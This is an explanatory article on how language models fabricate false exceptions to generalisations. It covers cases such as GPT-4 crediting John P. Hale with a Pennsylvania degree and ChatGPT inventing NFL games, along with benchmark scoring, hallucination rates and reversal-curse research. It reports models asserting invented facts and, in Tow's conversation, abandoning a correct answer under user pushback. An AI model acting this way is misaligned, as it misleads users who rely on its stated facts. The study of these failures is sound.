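# Fabricated counter-examples by language models: how they arise and how to detect them

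## What a fabricated counter-example is

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. People often use these assistants to check whether a generalisation has exceptions. Sometimes the model gives a false exception. It may invent a person, or it may claim that a real, well-known person has a property they lack. "Fabricated counter-example" is a descriptive label for such an answer, not an established technical term. Researchers have mostly encountered the behaviour while studying hallucination, the wider tendency of models to produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

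Suppose a user writes that no senator from New Hampshire ever attended the University of Pennsylvania, and asks for an exception. The model's answer is John P. Hale, described as a senator from 1847 to 1853 and from 1855 to 1865 who graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and then went to Pennsylvania's law school. Hale was a real New Hampshire senator and the other details are correct, but he never attended that law school, which is the only detail that would make him an exception.

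The reply is a real one from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked it whether there was ever a senator from New Hampshire with that alma mater.

### The request and the question

The user in the example states a rule and asks for an exception, while Zhang and colleagues only asked whether such a senator had existed. Logically the two come to the same thing. Among the traditional forms of statement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *The Traditional Square of Opposition*, "No S is P" and "Some S is P" are contradictories, meaning that they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. In modern symbols:

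- No S is P: ∀x(Sx → ¬Px)
- Some S is P: ∃x(Sx & Px)

If S means "was a senator from New Hampshire" and P means "attended Pennsylvania", the first line means that, for every x, if x was a senator from New Hampshire, x did not attend Pennsylvania. The second means that at least one x was a senator from New Hampshire and attended Pennsylvania. Refuting the first by example requires naming an x that makes the second true. The existence question "was there ever an S that is P?" is about whether the second is true, so supporting a "yes" requires the same x. Logicians have since given up most of the square, because in contemporary logic "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" both count as true, since there are no unicorns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains that the contradictory relation survives, and this is the only relation the equivalence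 needs.

A request for an exception assumes that one exists, whereas a question about whether one exists can be answered "no". We can therefore only infer from results on existence questions how models respond to requests. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, comes closer to a request by reusing the senator questions and telling the model to name the senator if the answer is yes.

### Universal and generic claims

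"No senator from New Hampshire attended Pennsylvania" is a universal claim. It covers every senator the state has had, so one true exception is enough to refute it.

Many everyday generalisations, however, allow exceptions. "Ravens are black" is a generic: it ascribes a property to a kind and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out, carries no information about how many members have it. Asked how many ravens are black, one can reply "all" or "most" but not "ravens are black". A white raven is an exception, but it does not make the generic false. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe how generics differ in the exceptions they allow. "Squares have four sides" allows none, "birds fly" allows a minority, and "ducks lay eggs" holds only within a subclass of ducks. They count "Canadians are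 right-handed" as false although most Canadians are right-handed, so a majority is not always enough to make a generic true.

People confuse generic claims with universal ones, and so do models. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and on almost a fifth of trials even when they had just judged that male ducks do not. They then asked four models which quantifier best fitted a generic. All four sometimes chose "all" or "every", one for over 90% of the generics. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found that seven models became less willing to accept statements like "Birds fly" after reading that penguins don't, and also after reading that owls do, even though owls fit the generalization. Kirkpatrick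 and Sterken tested 28 models and report that most either misread generics as universal or failed to tell a default inference from a strict one. The newest results are more favorable to the models. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models weigh how common a property is against how distinctive it is, much as people do, though less clearly.

A model that mistakes a generic statement for a universal one may give a true exception and wrongly claim to have refuted the statement. This is a logical error and need not involve fabrication. Fabrication was a concern in a 2024 study by Allaway and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to write about 230,000 exceptions to some 17,000 generics. Exceptions were harder to write than confirming instances, and the two older systems used as baselines scored about 17 points lower on them. Because models invent facts,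 the researchers also used a second model to filter out false statements. In a check on 500 sentences, it caught 79% of the false ones.

This may not tell us much about senators. The study left out generics about people to avoid producing stereotypes, and a writer can often work out an exception to a claim about a kind without special knowledge. About 63% of the top-ranked exceptions of the plainest type for the animal generics were of this sort, such as birds with a broken wing. But nobody can work out which college a senator attended without knowing the senator's biography.

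### Sorting the answers

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a study of whether models can refute incorrect solutions to problems, gives a definition that also works well here. A claim has a set of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if everything that meets H also satisfies P. A counter-example is an x for which H(x) is true and P(x) is false. In the senator case, H is "represented New Hampshire" and P is "did not attend Pennsylvania". A proposed counter-example therefore fails if x does not exist, does not meet H, or satisfies P, as Hale does.

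The table sorts possible replies to the claim about Pennsylvania. Only the first row uses a different claim, because the original has no true exceptions.

| Reply | Example | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| A true exception | Hale, against the claim that no senator from New Hampshire attended Bowdoin | No |
| A real person with a false property | Hale, with a spell at Pennsylvania's law school | Yes |
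| A real person outside the class | A Pennsylvania graduate who sat for another state, presented as a senator from New Hampshire | Yes |
| An invented person | A senator with a plausible name and dates who never lived | Yes |
| A true but irrelevant exception | A governor of New Hampshire who attended Pennsylvania, presented as a governor | No |
| "There is none" | A flat denial that any such senator existed | No |
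| "I do not know" | No claim either way | No |

Every row marked "yes" contains a false statement of fact that the model offers as an exception. The reply with the irrelevant governor also fails, but everything in it is true, and a reader can see that the governor is not an exception without looking anything up. Allaway and colleagues had to screen for irrelevance separately, because their truth filter would not have caught it. For example, if a speaker stresses the first word in "BIRDS can fly", meaning birds as opposed to other animals, then bats are an exception, while "airplanes can fly" and "birds can sing" are true but irrelevant.

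"There is none" is a claim about the world, which is right for Pennsylvania but would be wrong for Bowdoin, whereas "I do not know" is an abstention and cannot be false in that way. A wrong denial is an error but not a fabrication, because it contains no name. Some replies are harder to classify. GPT-4 occasionally began with a phrase like "There is no record of a U.S. Senator", which could be read as caution about incomplete records, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as a commitment to "no". A hedged guess such as "Possibly Hale, but check" does not count as a fabricated counter-example, because the term covers only exceptions stated as fact. How much hedging is enough to exclude a reply is a matter of judgement.

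### How a model comes to write such an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer x₁, …, xₙ is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

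The program may always choose the most probable token, as in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, or it may draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how widely the choice is spread. Once the text contains "Yes" and "His name was", the names of New Hampshire senators become likely continuations, and after the name, so do the details of a senator's life. The program does not check these against a register of senators. A developer can connect the model to a search engine, which adds retrieved pages to the prompt, but the model still generates its answer token by token. Reasoning models generate the long working they write before an answer in the same way. Each token also stays in the text and influences later ones, so an early wrong "Yes" can lead to further false claims, an effect Zhang and colleagues call snowballing.

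The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns facts as a by-product. If enough text about Hale mentions Bowdoin, "Bowdoin" becomes a likely word after "Hale graduated from", but a fact that few texts mention may have almost no effect on the parameters.

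After pretraining alone, a model continues documents and is not much use for answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer typically shows it example conversations and then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback. Allaway and colleagues summarise this second step as deriving a reward function from people's preferences between texts and training the model to write text that scores well on it. The text people prefer will often be true, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

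### Lying, error and sycophancy

To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, normally in order to mislead. GPT-4's answer about Hale may not have been a lie, even though the model could evidently produce the right fact. When Zhang and colleagues asked it in a new session whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, it answered that it was Bowdoin. But the two answers came from separate runs on different prompts, and models often contradict themselves when the wording changes, so the second answer does not show that the first was meant to deceive. In another case from the same study, GPT-4 was asked for a senator from North Carolina who had attended Dartmouth College, and it named Willis Smith, who never went there. In a separate session, it repeated that Smith had attended Dartmouth and added a graduation year, 1917. The initial answers about Hale and Smith are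 both fabricated counter-examples, because the term describes the answer and leaves open what, if anything, the model believed.

Fabrication is harder to distinguish from ordinary error. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Mike Caulfield, who writes on digital literacy, complaining that "hallucination" once meant claims made up out of nothing but had come to cover any mistake. In December 2024 Willison himself had used the word when Google's AI summary included a sequel to the film *Encanto*, with a release date. The details came from a wiki for fan-made ideas, and after some objections he conceded that this was not the classic kind of hallucination, since the model had summarised the pages it received. By the same reasoning, a model that finds Hale on a mistaken list of Pennsylvania alumni and repeats it has made an ordinary error. Readers can check for this by opening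 the source page if the system used search, but they usually can't tell if the model answered from memory, so published error rates count both kinds of mistake together.

Sycophancy, which Leidinger and colleagues define as susceptibility to being swayed by what the user believes, is different again. In the opening example, a sycophantic model could defer to the user's stated rule and correctly reply that there is no exception, or defer to the user's evident expectation of an exception and supply one. But deference to the user cannot be the whole explanation, because the question that Zhang and colleagues asked expressed no belief and GPT-4 still named Hale.

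Explanations of the behaviour often use "steering" to mean any pressure towards a kind of answer regardless of the facts. This pressure can come from a prompt whose wording presupposes an exception, or from training that rewards naming somebody over admitting ignorance. Researchers can also steer a model directly by changing its internal state while it runs. Abassy and colleagues did this in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They shifted the hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes between input and output, along directions such as one that tracks how common a property is, and the models' ratings of generics moved as predicted.

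## Documented cases and measured rates

### A team name without an "s"

In September 2025, people began posting ChatGPT's answers to the question of whether any National Football League team has a name that doesn't end in "s". All 32 names end in "s", so the answer is no. *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question*, Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, describes an exchange in which ChatGPT answered that there were two such teams. It then listed the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, noting beside each name that it ends in "s". After several more paragraphs, it promised the correct answer "for real this time" and named three more teams that end in "s". Other users got the right answer after a similar ramble, and Futurism's own attempts went much the same way.

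Mariani (2025), in *ChatGPT - Simple Question - Confused Response*, posted a complete ChatGPT reply on a programming forum, but without the exact prompt or the model version. The reply stated that most team names are plurals, then listed the Dolphins and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers as exceptions, each with the note "ends with s". It also offered the Miami Heat and the Utah Jazz, while noting that both play basketball. The closest it came to a true exception was the Washington Football Team, a former name of the Washington Commanders. It twice reached the answer "none" and continued. Immediately after the second "none", it claimed that exactly two teams break the rule, the Dolphins and the Cleveland Browns.

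This case is hard to classify. ChatGPT falsely stated that two exceptions exist, but it gave nearly every team it named together with the detail that rules the team out, so no reader would come away believing that "Dolphins" lacks an "s". The case is still useful because the property is visible in the name, so ChatGPT did not need an obscure fact that it might have failed to learn. Models often misjudge spelling, but in Mariani's transcript ChatGPT got the last letter right each time it checked one. Its error was claiming that exceptions existed, and the checks never made it drop that claim for long.

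ChatGPT then combined a light model for easy prompts with a slower reasoning model for hard ones. Landymore suspects that the light model handled the question, but he reports no test of this. He also recalls that earlier the same month, users had asked ChatGPT whether a seahorse emoji exists. It insisted that one does, although the official emoji set has never included one.

### Football games that never took place

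A year earlier, Adam Tow, an app developer, had published a longer conversation that included his prompts. In *ChatGPT fumbles NFL football facts*, Tow (2024) had just seen a game between the San Francisco 49ers and the New York Jets end 32–19, and he asked whether an NFL game had ever ended with that score. ChatGPT answered that the Cleveland Browns had beaten the New York Giants 32–19 on 15 October 1967. Tow asked for the box score and got one, with three touchdowns by Cleveland's Leroy Kelly and a sack of the Giants' quarterback, Fran Tarkenton, in his own end zone. Tow looked the game up and found that the teams had played on 29 October, not 15 October, and that the Giants had won 38–34.

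Kelly and Tarkenton were real players, so the box score credits well-known people with things they did not do. It is also inconsistent, because the plays listed for Cleveland add up to 33 points, not 32. "Yes" was still the right answer to Tow's question, because the 49ers and the Jets had just played a game that ended with that score. A model can fabricate an exception even when a real one exists.

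Tow next asked about a 9–9 tie, a score he knew had never occurred. ChatGPT named a game between the Denver Broncos and the Miami Dolphins on 16 November 1975. When Tow objected, it correctly answered that there had never been such a tie. Tow then called this response incorrect and asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT reversed itself again and named a 1933 game between the Chicago Bears and the Chicago Cardinals. It retracted that claim only after Tow linked to a page of records.

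In his last test, Tow told ChatGPT to give him a game that ended 49–26. He knew of three, including the 1995 Super Bowl between the 49ers and the San Diego Chargers. ChatGPT named a victory by the Kansas City Chiefs over the Arizona Cardinals in September 1995, which was not one of them. When Tow pressed further, it replied, also incorrectly, that it could find no verified game with that score.

All of this comes from one conversation in 2024. The early wrong answers stayed in the text that ChatGPT was continuing, so the later ones are not independent evidence.

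### Well-known people in researchers' tests

Researchers can write questions about named people so that the right answer is known in advance. *HALoGEN*, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, does this in several of those tasks. Its developers ran the prompts on 14 models and published some of the replies. When asked whether a senator from Kentucky had ever attended the University of Pennsylvania, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, answered yes and named John Breckinridge. Breckinridge did represent Kentucky, but according to the benchmark's records, no Kentucky senator attended Pennsylvania. Like GPT-4's answer about Hale, this reply gives a real senator a false college.

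Another task prompts models to describe "the famous meeting" between two people whose lifetimes did not overlap. The developers drew 1,500 such pairs from a list of 400 notable figures. Falcon 40B, an openly released model, wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani had worked together on a television show in the early 1960s, written a play in 1965 and stayed friends until Rivers died in 2014. When asked about Albert Einstein and Paulo Schroeber, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, replied that there was no record of a meeting. Because these prompts assume the meeting happened, they are closer to a request for an exception than the senator questions are.

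In a third task, models are asked for more items than exist. The larger Llama 3 70B was told to list three planets whose names end in "a", or to write "no response" if it could not. It answered "Alba; Neptuna; Pluta". When told to list 41 American states ending in "b", it replied that there were only four and gave Alabama, Alaska, Delaware and Nebraska. This answer is much like the NFL one, except that the model did not correct itself.

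### How the senator test works

*HALoGEN* took its 500 senator questions from Zhang and colleagues' work on snowballing. Zhang's team paired every state with each of twelve popular colleges, turned each pair into a question, and removed the pairs for which a senator from that state had attended that college. The correct answer is therefore always "no". The model has to begin its reply with yes or no.

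A program then breaks the reply into units. It finds the "yes" or "no" by matching text, uses another language model to pull out the senator's name, and runs a tool that recognises personal names. Since no right answer contains a senator, the program doesn't check anybody's biography. It counts a "yes" as false and every name as false. For a reply y with a set of units P, the score is

f(y) = (number of unsupported units in P) / (number of units in P)

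and a model's hallucination score is the average of f over the replies in which it did not abstain. "Yes, John Breckinridge" has two unsupported units and scores 1. A bare "no" scores 0.

Scoring by program takes few resources and is mostly reliable, but it loses some distinctions. The score is the same whether the model names a real senator with a false college, a real person who was never a senator, or a person who never existed. "No" followed by any name scores one half, even if the rest of the reply is true. The program also recognises abstentions by matching stock phrases, including "There doesn't seem to be", so it can count a cautious denial as an abstention.

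*HALoGEN* pools the senator questions with two other sets of 500 to score each model. The correct answer is always yes in the set about whether a number is prime, and always no in the set about whether a series of flights connects two cities. The table gives this pooled score and three related measures, and lower is better in every column. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are of historical interest only.

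| Model | Senators, primes and flights: hallucination score | Counting and listing items: hallucination score | Impossible lists: share attempted | Impossible meetings: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
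| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| RedPajama 7B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| RedPajama 3B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The pooled score only loosely limits what a model's senator score could have been. GPT-4 answered nearly every question, so its 0.86 is an average over three sets of equal size. Its senator score must have been at least about 0.58 (3 × 0.86 − 2), which assumes the worst possible score of 1.0 on both primes and flights. A lower pooled score may give no useful limit.

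The scores may also reflect a tendency to give the same answer more than they reflect knowledge. A program that always printed "no" would be right about every senator and every flight and wrong about every prime. It would score 0.33, which is lower, and therefore better, than any of the fourteen models. RedPajama 3B, a small and generally weak model, came closest with 0.39. We can't tell from the pooled figure whether that score came from more knowledge of senators or from a tendency to answer "no".

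GPT-4 accepted almost none of the impossible meetings but did badly on the yes-or-no questions. This may be because dates alone show that people from different centuries could not have met, whereas nothing about a senator and a college is obviously wrong. The largest version of Llama 2 did worse on the yes-or-no questions than the smallest, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.57 (higher is worse).

### Tracing the senator errors to training data

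A false statement about a senator's education could come from a false statement in the training data, or the data could have been right and the model wrong anyway. *HALoGEN* sorts errors by what the pretraining data contained:

- Type A: the correct fact was there, but the model still hallucinated.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was there, or the model took a fact out of its context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one was there, and the model over-generalised.

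An error can be both Type A and Type B, because a large collection of text may contain the truth and a falsehood about the same person.

For the senators, the researchers examined 500 instances from five Llama models and OLMo. They took each senator's real colleges from Wikidata, a public database, and searched the text collections. They counted an error as Type A if the collections contained a Wikipedia article giving the correct college. They counted it as Type B if the senator's name occurred alongside the wrong college and a sample of ten documents supported the false claim, and as Type C if no document contained the name with either college.

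Type A errors were common for the Llama models. *HALoGEN* plots the split between the three types in a chart but gives no percentages in its text. Bad source material therefore does not look like the main explanation for the false colleges, at least for Llama.

There are three reasons to be careful with this finding. Meta has not disclosed what it trained the Llama models on, so the researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web text, as a likely stand-in. OLMo is the only one of the six models with public training data. The test for Type A is also easy to pass, because a single Wikipedia article is enough and American senators generally have one, so a fact can be present in the data without the model having learned it. Finally, the researchers searched for facts as the models had stated them, which would miss a fact that a document only implies.

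When models invented software packages, the invented names often occurred in the data. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 did, some of them as the names of private files or of parts of other packages. But when models invented meetings between two people, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so the models had little text from which to copy a meeting.

### Current models

For newer models, the most widely reported figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In April 2026 it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and the humanities, and models answered them without search or other tools. The scoring penalises wrong answers but not refusals. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, explains that the test's "hallucination rate" leaves out everything the model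 got right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of the whole test.

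Other developers had already done much better on this measure. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record in March with a rate of 22%, although it trailed the leading models in general ability.

The most recent figure, 4.2%, is far lower. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, which replaced questions that had become too easy or public and corrected faulty ones. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is still defined as it was in April, Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of the 55% or fewer that it missed) and declined or only partly answered the others it missed. Because the questions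 have changed since April, the drop from 86% or even 22% is not an exact measure of progress. The figure also comes from a secondary news site and concerns a model that had not yet been released. Still, it suggests that developers can now train a capable model to avoid guessing in most cases where it does not know the answer, at least on direct questions.

Developers' own reports are harder to turn into rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to bb.lv's summary, the newer model's individual claims were correct 23% more often, and its replies contained 3% fewer factual errors. OpenAI notes that these conversations are not a representative sample. The results show that the newer model improved on difficult material, but they don't give an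 error rate for ordinary use.

Web search reduces hallucinations, but models still often cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, starts from 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming and adds two follow-ups to each. In February 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of references that failed from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so this problem remained more common than failed references. Checking only that a source exists won't catch it, just as checking that a senator exists won't catch an invented degree.

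### Why there is no rate for fabricated counter-examples

A rate for fabricated counter-examples would be the share of requests for an exception to which a model replies with a false one. AA-Omniscience instead counts factual mistakes of every kind, as a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5's 86% and Carbon's 4.2% therefore do not show how often a request for an exception would produce an invented one.

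On a test of recall, a model that does not know the answer can decline and avoid the penalty. If a user asks for a senator from New Hampshire who attended the University of Pennsylvania, declining is honest, but the correct answer is that there was none. The model can justify that answer only if it knows something about every senator the state has had. A model might be good at declining direct questions and still be poor at recognizing that no example exists, which the AA-Omniscience rate does not measure.

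*HALoGEN*'s senator questions have the right form but are not enough to establish a rate of fabricated counter-examples. They cover only one subject and twelve colleges. None of them has a true exception, so they can't measure how often a model fabricates one when a real one exists, as ChatGPT did with the 49–26 score, or how often it wrongly denies that one exists. A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. The tested models are also too old for the results to represent the models people use now, many of which can search the web.

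Counts of incidents don't show how often models fabricate an answer when asked. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. A lawyer who asks for a case supporting some proposition is asking an existence question, so some of these citations may have arisen in much the same way as the false senators. But nobody knows how many times lawyers asked and got a real case, or were correctly told that there was none. The posted transcripts have the same problem, because people have more reason to share an exchange in which ChatGPT contradicts itself about the Dolphins than one in which it simply answers "no".

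## Missing facts and facts that cannot be searched for

GPT-4's false claim about John P. Hale could have arisen in at least three ways. The model may never have learned where Hale studied. It may have learned that he went to Bowdoin College but been unable to recall senators by the college they attended. Or it may have learned the right fact and still written something more typical of a senator. The answer would read the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell these failures apart.

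### Facts that occur only once

A model can work out which of two numbers is larger, but it can know an arbitrary fact, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, only if its training text states it. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well must get some of these arbitrary facts wrong, and that the minimum error rate depends on how many of them occur only once in the training data.

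The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole facts. If a calibrated model writes each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements also occur in real text with an average probability of z. The simplest version of the result needs several further conditions:

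- Each training document states at most one fact, and everything the documents state is true.
- Possible false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (F / H) − 7/√n

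Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that occur in exactly one document, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of possible false ones. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones.

The argument starts from an old statistical estimate. If 20% of the training documents state a fact found in no other document, then about 20% of future documents will state a fact that is new to the model. A calibrated model must therefore assign at least about 20% probability to statements it has never seen. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

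Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 of which state a fact that appears nowhere else, so M is 0.20. Suppose also that there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives

0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1927

so at least 19% of what the model writes will be false, even though it never read a false sentence. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4%. At 0.20 or above, the formula guarantees nothing.

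A developer can therefore reduce a model's hallucination rate below the bound by making the model less calibrated, for example by training it to decline when it does not know. Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training already reduces hallucination while making models somewhat less calibrated, although Kalai and colleagues later argued that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. The bound applies to pretraining and does not imply that a finished assistant must hallucinate.

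The bound doesn't explain the answer about Hale very well. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that occur more than once, and a senator's college usually appears in many documents. *HALoGEN* traced the senator errors, and its results also suggest that the right college was often in the training text. A model may still fail to learn a repeated fact, perhaps because its parameters have to hold so much else, but the proof addresses a different problem.

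### Rare facts about famous people

The formula counts facts, not people, and a famous person can have many facts that hardly anyone writes about. Thousands of texts may give a senator's party and state, and many will name the college where he earned his degree, but very few will mention a school he left after one term or a language he learned as a child. A user who wants an unusual exception is often asking about details like these, so a model can be reliable on the main points of a biography and still have learned very few of the details the user needs.

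Texts also rarely state what a person did not do. Probably no biography of Hale states that he never attended the University of Pennsylvania. A reader infers it because the biography lists where he studied and would have included Pennsylvania if he had gone there. The model has to make the same inference from a record that it may have learned only in part. If so, the model has no basis for ruling out Pennsylvania.

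In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to questions about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 invented names, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that occurred in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They then asked 21 models whether these things existed, what the names meant, and when or where the things originated. They counted a reply as a hallucination unless another model judged it to be an abstention.

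Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The low rates partly reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. Larger models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, failed on 3% of the existence questions about invented technical terms but on 29% of those about invented events, works and places. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that about 17% contained false information about something related.

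They also asked about real things, some rare (at most 15 occurrences in the collection) and some common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.755 with those for rare things and at 0.322 with those for common things. Models therefore seem to treat rare things much like things that do not exist.

This supports the idea that missing knowledge leads to fabrication, but it may not apply to famous people. Jung and Gonen removed people from one of their main sources of names, and their rare items were seldom mentioned at all. In contrast, a model has seen a famous senator's name many times, even if the fact in question is obscure.

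### From a property back to a person

Answering "Where did John P. Hale study?" means finding a property of a given person, while answering "Which New Hampshire senator studied at Pennsylvania?" means finding a person with a given property. A database can easily answer the second question by filtering its senators by state and college and returning an empty list. A language model answering from memory has no such table to filter.

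The model could instead rely on a direct association between the college and a senator's name. But if no senator fits, there is no correct association to find, and the result looks the same as when a senator does fit but the model failed to recall him. The model could also list every senator from the state and recall where each one studied, but this works only if the list is complete and every recalled college is correct.

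In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse": models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't say who Bob's wife is. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model only on facts in the forward direction, it answered almost none of the reversed questions. Changing the training data raised its success rate to 50%.

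The likely cause is word order. Pretraining on "Hale graduated from Bowdoin" makes "Bowdoin" more likely after "Hale", but barely makes "Hale" more likely after "Bowdoin". Learning the reverse requires text that mentions the college first, such as a list of its graduates. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates word order from the meaning of inverse relations, such as husband and wife, in controlled experiments. The models had learned the relations, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

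Even then, the model may not have learned the relation as a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines two training methods that hide some words and make the model predict them. Both reduced the reversal curse, but inside the models the reversed fact remained far from the original one, as if the two were stored as separate entries. With one of the methods, reverse accuracy fell to 0% if training never hid the name that came first. If models generally store facts this way, a fact that is well known in one direction may still be missing in the other.

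The effect is smaller in current models but hasn't disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, a forward question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

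GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning first, the strongest models did not reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Recall counted as reliable only if the model got both directions right in two different wordings. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked forwards and 74% when asked in reverse.

Trouble with rare facts also turned out to be mostly a problem of recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the unpopular ones. This suggests that models' errors are now less often explained by facts they never learned, at least for facts on Wikipedia. But page visits measure a page's popularity, not how often people repeat a particular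 fact on it, so the comparison can't distinguish facts about obscure people from obscure facts about famous people.

Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple choice, and the reverse questions were then no harder than the forward ones. They conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, the models may have needed only the forward fact, because once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the question. In either case, a model can be better at judging a name than at finding one, as GPT-4 was when it gave the right college in answer to a separate question about Hale.

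### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models can write out candidates before they answer, which helps particularly with reverse questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's recall of stored facts rose from about 83% to 95% on forward questions and from about 74% to 93% on reverse ones. Reasoning helped much less with facts that the models had not stored, as expected if it mainly helps them recall what they have learned.

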